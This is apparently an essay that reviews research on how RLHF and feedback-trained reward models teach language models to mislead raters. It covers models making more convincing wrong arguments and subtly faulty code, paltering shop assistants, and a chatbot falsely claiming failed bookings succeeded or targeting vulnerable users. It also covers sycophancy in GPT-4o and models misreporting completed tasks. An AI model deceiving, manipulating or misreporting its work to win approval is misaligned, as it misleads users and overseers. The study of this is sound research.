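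*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes any systematic bias in a learned reward to the people who gave the feedback. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, so will the reward model. The paper's analysis sets aside the limits of finite data and of the model itself, which can let an inherited bias survive. Without those limits, the argument is reasonable for two answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't cover the gap between languages, which even unlimited comparisons within each language wouldn't close.

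A preference for agreement can also arise when an AI supplies the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to choices that a Gemma model made using the constitution for Anthropic's Claude as a guide. The constitution discourages flattery, but the reward model still gave positive weight to sycophancy. No human rater made those choices, but Gemma's own training may have included human feedback, so the bias could have come from human raters through Gemma.

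Outsiders can't run these checks on most published reward models. Fein and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't show whether the penalty for hesitation came from raters, the starting model or the selection of training data. Christian and colleagues couldn't trace the low scores for minority groups to a particular decision either, because developers document their training data and methods too poorly.

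## What language models learn when trained to win raters' approval

A bias in a reward model can do increasing damage once a developer trains another model to score highly on that reward model. The model earns reward for false statements that raters miss and loses it for those they catch, so it learns to make more of the former and fewer of the latter. As training continues, a growing share of its false statements are ones that raters miss, even if the raters are as careful as they were at the start.

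The size of this effect depends on τ, the weight of the penalty that keeps the new model close to the starting one. The policy that maximises reward minus this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score / τ)

Suppose a model writes reports about walls that are all still damp, and each report's score is the share of raters who approve of that kind of report. In this made-up example, the approval rates never change:

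| Kind of report | Approval rate | Share before training | Share with τ = 0.2 | Share with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the damp | 30% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Clumsy claim that the wall is dry | 20% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| Convincing claim that the wall is dry | 70% | 10% | 49% | 88% |

When τ is 0.1, average approval rises from 31 to 65 per cent, although every wall is as damp as before. The *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right, rises from 32.5 to 69 per cent for the two kinds of false claim. Lang, Foote and colleagues call behaviour *deceptive inflation* when it scores better because the rater overestimates the state more than before.

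The example assumes that the model can't do anything about the damp. If it could mend the wall, and 90 per cent of raters approved of a truthful report that the wall was mended, strong training would favour mending it. So it matters whether an experiment gives the model a realistic chance of earning approval honestly, which is the main issue in the dispute over the best-known experiment.

### Testing the effect on human evaluators

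Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge the output of language models before and after this kind of training. They used two tasks with answers they could check independently:

- In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens on average.
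- In the programming task, the model had to write a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers trained against two reward models. The *task-specific* one learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. The *general* one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models.

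The researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated at only 0.49 with the verdicts.

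Thirty-five native English speakers from the freelance website Upwork judged the reading answers. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dismissed those who did badly or worked carelessly in a practice phase. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after its training. Each task used 250 questions.

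| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise wasn't caused by the model failing on different questions.

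Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible or lazy evaluators could explain the results. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the experiment. On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

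Training also made the reading model's wrong answers harder to catch. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, and it invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence sounded more relevant. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

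The trained model's faulty programs had more complicated logic and fewer helper functions than the original model's, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test its evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests but passed every test its evaluator wrote.

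The researchers also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiments. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

Finally, the researchers tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe, which did little better than chance. A similar probe had been almost perfect (an AUROC of 99.3 per cent) on a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector tested on deception that was trained in deliberately will also find errors that got past the raters.

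### The missing passages

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard RLHF pipeline and the misleading behaviour as unintended. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment but noticed that their copies of the trained reading model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The starting model that Wen's team published already chose B in 88.5 per cent of cases.

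When Chandna and his co-authors read the code, they found two problems with the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they couldn't check the answer and could only judge whether the argument sounded right. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut it off at 482 tokens. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question.

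In most cases, then, the model could only guess the answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish good guesses from bad ones. Training could still improve the argument, and it did. Similarly, the model in the damp-wall example can change the report but not the wall.

The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest the token limit may have rewarded dense code, which is harder to read. They didn't rerun this experiment, but say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

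They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, correcting it so that both the reward model and the model in training received the whole passage. This required Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the passage.

| Version of the reading experiment | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
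|---|---|---|
| Original | about 52% | about 50% |
| Corrected | 49% | 72% |

These figures are from the main comparison. In an appendix to the critique, the corrected model's accuracy rises from 36 to 70 per cent during training, so it starts lower but ends at a similar level.

In another run, they kept the new model and instructions but removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passages clearly accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The new model or instructions were enough to remove that pattern, so it is hard to accept their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for it.

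Chandna and his co-authors didn't repeat the human study, so their test of this pattern also doesn't settle whether the model would mislead people more often after training. A model could become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, and evaluators would then still approve more of its wrong answers. Their corrected model still answered 28 per cent of the questions wrongly, and nobody has measured whether those answers would fool people more often than wrong answers from before training.

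They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they accept that this has already happened in released systems trained on feedback from users. But they object that this experiment provides little information about how often it happens in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators.

### What the original experiment still supports

Wen's team replied in a version of the critique posted in December 2025. They said that they had deliberately built flaws into the rewards to imitate people who can't check a long text in a few minutes, but that they hadn't prompted the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that many companies cut off long inputs to save computing power, though they agreed that the largest developers may not need to. They stood by the word "unintended" but accepted that others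 could reasonably define it differently.

The reply is partly convincing. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes most people well over three minutes to read, so a real rater would have to judge parts of many arguments without checking them. But the evaluators could at least look up a quotation and the reward model couldn't, so it was a poor stand-in for them. The reply also doesn't explain why a developer would want a model to answer questions about passages it hadn't seen. Readers of the original paper could easily miss that the reward models weren't given the passage. An appendix lists their inputs, but the main text never draws attention to the omission.

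The human results are still informative about the models that people judged. Training against a scorer that couldn't check the answers produced arguments that convinced people who could partly check them, even though those people had played no part in the training. The programming result also stands for now, since nobody has published a corrected version. But the rise in the false positive rate from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent isn't an estimate of what RLHF normally does.

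The conditions in the flawed experiment may be more typical for a classifier of outcomes than those in the corrected one. A developer who forgets to provide the passage can add it later, but has nothing comparable to add when a classifier scores descriptions of outcomes that nobody has checked. The critique shows how much a model can improve when the scorer has the relevant facts, which is also a reason to worry about cases where the scorer lacks them.

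### A shopping assistant that knows more than the customer

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the assistant did have the facts. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that aims to influence people without regard for whether it is true. The task, Marketplace, simulates an online shop in 1,200 scenarios. In each one, a customer chooses between three products but can see only their prices. The assistant has a list of the products' features, and the customer asks about one feature.

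The researchers took the cheapest product in each scenario and created three versions of its list entry. In one, the product had the feature the customer wanted. In another, it lacked the feature, and the third gave no information about it. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to find the feature at the lowest price, so the assistant would have the most to lose by honestly reporting that the feature was missing. A language model then classified each of the assistant's statements about the feature as positive, negative or uncertain. The table shows how often the assistant made a positive claim before and after RLHF.

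| What the assistant's list contained | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

If the three versions are equally common, a positive claim from the larger model, Llama-3-8B, meant a 73 per cent chance that the product had the feature before the model was trained with RLHF. After RLHF, the chance was 39 per cent, hardly better than the 33 per cent a customer would have assumed without asking. Satisfaction still went up, and more than 80 per cent of the trained model's responses received the top rating of 5.

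One explanation would be that training had damaged the model's ability to read the list. Liang and colleagues looked for this by asking the model about the feature separately, as a multiple-choice question, and recording the probability it gave to each option. They treat this probability as the model's internal belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index" from the beliefs and the claims:

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

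The index is close to 0 if a model claims that a feature is present whenever it gives that a high probability, and 1 if its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score close to 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Positive claims also increased, especially where the model gave the feature a low probability.

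Liang and his co-authors conclude that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it. The measurement fits both that conclusion and the earlier experiments in which probes recovered right answers from models that gave wrong ones. But a multiple-choice answer is still an output of the model, so it is indirect evidence of what the network represents, and the same training could have affected it.

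### More paltering

The researchers also used OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, to look for four kinds of misleading language in the assistant's responses. All four became more common in the shop after RLHF. Paltering rose most, by 57.8 per cent, followed by unverified claims (55.6 per cent), empty rhetoric (39.8 per cent) and vague qualifiers (26.8 per cent). The increases were much smaller on two other sets of questions. Paltering rose by 7.9 per cent when the model played various other kinds of assistant and by 4.1 per cent on political questions.

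In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a television with an OLED display. The original model replied that two of the three products had no display type specified and the third was not OLED. After RLHF, the model replied that the two televisions with unspecified displays "could potentially deliver" better picture quality with deeper blacks. This describes the advantages of an OLED display without stating that either television has one. A customer who knows little about televisions might well buy the cheaper of the two.

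Liang and his co-authors measured the harm by comparing how much evaluators benefited from their purchases when a response contained each kind of language. Paltering was associated with a drop in the benefit score of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after. The drop for unverified claims hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after). They take these results as evidence that paltering became more harmful.

However, an assistant has more reason to palter when a product lacks the feature, and such a product is a worse purchase whatever the assistant writes. The analysis controls for the other three kinds of language but not for the product's features, so some of the drop may come from bad products rather than from the paltering itself.

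The counts of paltering are also less reliable than the rise in false claims, because it is harder to decide whether a response is misleading than whether it claims that a product has a feature. The researchers compared the AI judge with more than a thousand human participants, whose agreement with one another about what was misleading was very low (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.18). The judge matched the majority's view in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and in every case where at least 80 per cent of participants agreed.

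Both models are small and came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, which also tested feedback given after simulated outcomes. The main text of *Machine Bullshit* describes the training goal as immediate user satisfaction but doesn't identify the people or models whose ratings it used. If a language model simulated the customers, the results show which responses that model rates highly. Real customers might be more suspicious or ask for the product's specifications.

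### Training on feedback from users

Developers can also collect feedback from a chatbot's users, typically as a thumbs up or thumbs down. This costs much less than paying annotators and reflects what users like, but users rate a response when they receive it, often before they know how the advice turned out. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings. Micah Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen's experiment.

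Language models played the users and gave the feedback. In each round, the system collected conversations, kept those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the chatbot on them before the next round. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful behaviour.

One of the tasks was booking tickets. The chatbot used a booking tool that always returned an error, and the user couldn't see the tool or its output. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, it mostly stopped doing so and learned three other responses:

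- It claimed that the booking had gone through.
- It tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather.
- It carried on as if it had never tried to book, and asked for more details.

This task closely resembles the damp-wall example. The chatbot couldn't make the booking succeed, so it could improve its ratings only by changing what the user believed or wanted. The users weren't unusually gullible. Anyone who can't see the error might thank the chatbot for a ticket that doesn't exist. A real user would discover the problem at the airport, but by then the training data would already include the good rating.

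In the other tasks, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, leave out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agree strongly with users' political views. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. In the task about risky choices, for instance, users who took the harmful option had a good experience, so they gave better ratings.

### Misleading only the users who reward it

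Most real users probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran another version of the experiment in which only some users gave this kind of feedback. They described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other users appropriate advice.

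A developer who reads a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. If 2 per cent of conversations are harmful, a sample of 50 has about a 36 per cent chance of containing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often didn't detect the change either, and some of the manipulative models scored better on them than the original model.

The descriptions probably made vulnerable users easier to recognise than they would be in practice, because the researchers told another language model to include the relevant traits. Real users reveal a good deal about themselves in long conversations, but the signs may be more ambiguous. The experiment shows that training can produce this kind of targeting when the signs are available, but it didn't measure how often that happens with real users.

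The researchers tried mixing in safety training and using language models to filter out problematic conversations. These measures helped in some tasks but not in others, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Based on the table at the start of the section, we would expect this from any imperfect filter, because it removes the obvious cases while the subtle ones still earn the reward.

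The trained models also wrote out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Some of this reasoning described strategies for influencing the user, but more of it justified the behaviour that training had rewarded. Anyone who reads such a scratchpad to check on the model is judging another description, which may be as one-sided as the answer.

### Sycophancy in a released model

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a setting where misleading answers could win approval. Reports from released systems concern real users, but the developer has usually changed several things at once, so the cause is harder to establish.

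The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably made the problem worse.

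OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on similar signals. The model did well in standard evaluations, and users in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release, and its process included no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. If the same preference for agreeable answers influences both the training and the test, a good test result can't show that the training went well.

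This account supports the main finding of Williams and his co-authors, but it is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own mistake. The company didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. The case concerns flattery and agreement, and isn't evidence that user feedback made GPT-4o invent facts or conceal failures.

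### When the user reads a summary of the work

Language models increasingly carry out long tasks, such as changing a program or searching through documents, and then report what they did. The user often reads only the report. Here, the finished work is the state and the report is the description. If a model fails to fix a bug but reports that all the tests pass, a user who doesn't run the tests may well approve.

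When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can learn during training to claim that they have completed a task when they haven't. It estimated that, in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, 4.8 per cent of responses from its earlier model o3 were deceptive, compared with 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's reasoning responses. In a separate test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time.

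OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the figures don't describe its current ones. The estimates for ordinary use cover several kinds of deception, including overconfident answers, and depend on an automated monitor that can make mistakes. Still, the figures show that widely used models sometimes misreported what they had done and that a developer could reduce the rate considerably.

False reports by programming models are weaker evidence about the cause of misreporting than the booking experiment, in which the chatbot was rewarded only for approval from users who couldn't see that the booking had failed. Developers often train programming models with automatic tests instead of human verdicts. If the tests check only the code, a false report doesn't affect the model's reward, and the model may have learned to misreport elsewhere in its training. To find out how much of a released model's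 misreporting comes from raters seeing only its reports, a developer would have to train two copies on the same tasks, one with raters who see only the report and one with raters who also see the work.

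## Labels on large-scale situations that no rater can observe

A user who doubts a model's report about a bug can run the tests. A rater who doubts a description of a whole society has nothing to run. Nobody will later compare the label with the society itself, so a mistaken label stays in the training data. There are three reasons why a rater may be unable to observe a state:

- It can be too large. A rater who spent one second on each of ten billion people would need about 317 years. Statisticians can count and take samples, but then the rater reads their figures, which are another description.
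- It can lie in the future or be purely hypothetical. Next year's harvest will eventually test a forecast about it, though perhaps after the developer has trained the classifier. Nothing will ever test a label on a society that never exists.
- What matters in it can be hidden. Eli Tyre's unconscious copies of people, which only act as if they were having fun, are an example. A rater could share a room with one of them and still not know.

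One state can have all three problems. For example, a future civilisation of ten billion computer emulations is too large to inspect, doesn't exist yet, and may or may not contain any feelings.

### One society, two true descriptions

Two writers describe a hypothetical society of ten billion people, 200 years from now. In this society, 9.5 billion people live well and the other 500 million do forced labour. Every sentence in both descriptions is true.

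- The first writes: "Ninety-five per cent of people have secure homes, plenty of food and good medical care. The average person lives to 88, and no country has fought a war for a century."
- The second writes: "Five hundred million people do forced labour. One government rules the whole world, and for a century nobody has been able to vote it out."

| Fact about the society | "Ninety-five per cent" version | "Five hundred million" version |
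|---|---|---|
| How most people live | Included | Left to the reader |
| How the other 5 per cent live | Left to the reader | Included |
| Length of life | Included | Left to the reader |
| War and peace | Included | Left to the reader |
| Who governs | Left to the reader | Included |
| Whether people enjoy their lives | Left to the reader | Left to the reader |
| Whether life is getting better or worse | Left to the reader | Left to the reader |

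Each text fits many societies, so the reader has to imagine the details it leaves out. The label is roughly the reader's average rating of the societies they imagine, weighted by how likely each one seems.

Suppose a rater would score this society at +10 if the other 5 per cent were only less well off, and at −20 if they did forced labour. After reading the "ninety-five per cent" version, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of forced labour, so the label is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20), or +7. Another rater with the same values reads the "five hundred million" version, thinks the rest of the population is equally likely to live well (−20) or in poverty (−60), and gives a label of −40. The correct score is −20, so the labels are off by 27 and 20 points, even though both raters reasoned sensibly from what they read.

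People fill in details that a description leaves out. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people for their views on human extinction without specifying how it would happen. Participants split about evenly between assuming a sudden process and assuming a gradual one. Most imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone alive and caused a great deal of suffering. They also thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one. Their judgments of extinction therefore partly reflected a painful disaster that the question hadn't mentioned.

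### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Descriptions of large-scale situations often contain large numbers, and readers may not respond to them much. The best-known evidence comes from *contingent valuation*, a survey method that economists use to put a price on things nobody sells, such as clean rivers. Respondents read a description of such a thing and say how much they would pay for it.

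In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The government was likely to use a survey of this kind to price the damage, so Exxon had an interest in whether such surveys give valid results. It hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to study the question. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, later wrote that Exxon did not influence the choice of topics or how the team conducted the studies.

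*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that wire nets over the ponds would prevent this but raise the price of oil products. About a third read that 2,000 birds died each year, a third read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. All the shoppers then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for the nets.

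| Birds saved each year | Answers analysed | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The team found no statistically significant differences between the three groups' answers. On these averages, the price of saving one bird falls from four cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

Individual answers varied widely, so the survey could have missed a modest increase. A rough calculation from the reported spread gives a 95 per cent interval of −$21 to +$37 for the difference between the largest and smallest programmes, so the shoppers might have been willing to pay up to about 50 per cent more to save a hundred times as many birds. It would be unreasonable to expect them to pay a hundred times as much, because households have limited budgets and the first birds saved may matter most. But a limited budget is a poor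 explanation for a typical answer that stays at $25.

The questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". The researchers included these shares because people in earlier focus groups often worked out percentages for themselves. A shopper who paid attention to them would have seen three small losses, so the survey is weaker evidence that people ignore numbers in general. But for someone collecting labels, it suggests that a writer can make a hundredfold difference look unimportant by choosing which true figure to put beside it.

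The team's preparations also revealed some details that readers had imagined. In early interviews, several people were worried about children falling into the ponds when they named an amount, so the researchers added that the ponds were in remote areas. In focus groups, many people tried to estimate what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. In a companion survey about oil spills, the team removed the word "small" for spills of less than 50,000 gallons because people disliked its implication that such spills didn't matter. The researchers learned all this by questioning people about their answers, and could not have learned it from the dollar amounts alone.

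Economists have disagreed for decades about how much the bird survey proves. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, people who use the method readily concede that a survey can produce this kind of result, but deny that it is a general feature of such surveys. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) replied to a 2012 article by Desvousges and two co-authors, which had quoted a government panel's criteria for calling a survey's findings "unreliable".

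The dispute is hard to settle partly because, as Boyle writes in a foreword to the second edition of the bird study, nobody can observe the true value. Researchers can sometimes get close by comparing stated amounts with real sales. Two experiments with deer-hunting permits found errors of 25 and 33 per cent, a third experiment found none, and a study of strawberries found no significant difference. Hunters and shoppers know these goods well, but no comparable sale exists for 200,000 birds or a society of ten billion people.

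### How bad extinction seems

Human extinction is an extreme case of a state that no rater can observe. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes, but he thought the difference between the last two was bigger, because only the third would end humanity's future.

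Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with different outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants ranked the three, and those who gave the expected order then chose whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the second and third counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Each participant read one of five versions, and the table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad in each.

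| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Plain description with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a very long and far happier future | 77% | 67% |

The British sample had 1,251 participants and the US sample had 855. Every difference from the plain version was statistically significant except the one for sterility in the US sample (p = 0.059).

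Three of the changes alter the state itself. It is reasonable to think extinction would be worse if it prevented a wonderful future, so that result isn't a mistake. The reminder changed only the description, by adding that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. Most readers could have worked this out from the plain description, yet the reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

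Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who read the plain version focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. They also doubt that answers to the plain version are people's considered views. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, they found that people who expected a better future also thought extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). The plain version gives no information about the future, so raters' answers may reflect how good they expect it to be.

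The choice of raters mattered even more than the reminder. The researchers also surveyed 71 people who considered reducing the risk of such catastrophes the most important cause. Among those who read the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad. A developer who used the majority view as the label would get opposite labels from the public and this group for the same text.

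Coleman and colleagues found that the form of the question matters too. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The samples were different people, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but a classifier trained on answers to the first question would learn something quite different from one trained on answers to the second.

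In a further experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to become the top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent, but it fell to 9.5 per cent among people who had first answered a similar question about the deaths of everyone in a city of a million. The city question seems to have made the scale of extinction clearer. Yet it had no detectable effect on how the same people then divided resources between preventing extinction and other issues. On a scale from −3 to 3, the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it (p = 0.25). So even when a description helps people appreciate a large number, the effect may not carry over to their next judgment.

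### Whether a larger population is better

A classifier that scores whole societies also needs a way to compare populations of different sizes. *Was lockdown life worth living?* describes another of Parfit's cases, in which population B is twice as large as population A but has about two-thirds of its quality of life. If A has one billion people at level 9, B has two billion at level 6. Total well-being is then 9 billion in A and 12 billion in B, so someone who cares about the total will prefer B, while someone who cares about the average will prefer A.

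Both rules have consequences that most people find hard to accept. If each doubling is an improvement, repeating it eventually leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which the total view ranks above A. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. *Should vegans have children?* describes a similar problem for the average view, which ranks two perfectly happy people above the same two plus a million others who are very slightly less happy.

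A developer who can't choose between these rules might ask raters. But raters need concrete details to picture each outcome, and those details can affect their answers. Parfit illustrated B's lower quality of life with worse housing, overcrowded schools and more pollution. A rater who rejects B may be objecting to its larger population or just to the crowded schools.

There is little direct survey evidence on this question. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 American participants whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). This is close to the intuition of neutrality, which Pettersson (2013) describes in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* as the view that, within some range of well-being, creating a person is in itself neither good nor bad.

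Although the average was near the middle, the standard deviation was 1.73, so many participants probably had definite views that partly cancelled out. The average was also about three and a half standard errors above the midpoint, which suggests a slight overall lean towards "better". That lean could have a huge effect in a classifier. If a developer gives each extra happy life a value of zero, population size makes no difference, but even a tiny positive value multiplied by ten billion may outweigh everything else in the description.

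*When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* discusses a similar difficulty in medical ethics, where a few research volunteers take risks that could benefit a very large number of patients. The paper objects to giving reasonable people the facts and relying on their intuition, because nobody could then explain why one judgment is correct and another is not, or make sure that two judges weigh things the same way. It also argues that we have reason to expect intuitions to be unreliable in such cases. The same objections apply to a rater who reads "ten billion people" and gives a score.

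### Utilities fitted to written outcomes

Developers could have language models, instead of people, label descriptions of societies. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how models choose between described outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, including receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty rates and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

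The researchers used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, much as a developer fits Bradley-Terry scores to raters' comparisons. In their version, each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

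These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

The model reads only a sentence, so its utilities apply to descriptions of states. "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" doesn't specify how long the decline takes, what causes it, or whether it means ten percentage points. The study tested how models deal with such gaps by comparing a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the probability-weighted average of its utilities for victories by individual candidates. The two figures were closer in more capable models. A capable model therefore seems to score a vague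 description much as the raters in the imagined society do, by averaging over the more specific states it could refer to.

The study's most striking results are its exchange rates. To calculate them, the researchers described different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in one country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

With this curve, every tenfold increase in N adds the same amount of utility. The researchers could then calculate how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. They report that for OpenAI's GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

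Such ratios need care when raters hardly respond to quantity, because a small reaction to a name then produces a large exchange rate. In the bird survey, the shoppers' average offer rose by $8 when the number of birds rose a hundredfold, or about $4 for each tenfold increase. If they had offered $84 instead of $80 to save 2,000 birds of a prettier species, the logarithmic curve would imply that one pretty bird was worth ten plain ones. Mazeika and colleagues left out goods for which the curve fitted badly, but a nearly flat curve can fit just as well as a steep one.

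They also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it depended on presentation. They translated the prompts into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options and embedded the prompts in long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated, so the overall ranking doesn't seem to depend on formatting. But none of these changes replaced one true description of an outcome with a different true one, as the two descriptions of the imagined society do. A correlation can also stay high when many outcomes with similar utilities change places, because the full list covers such a wide range, including both a kayak and an asteroid impact.

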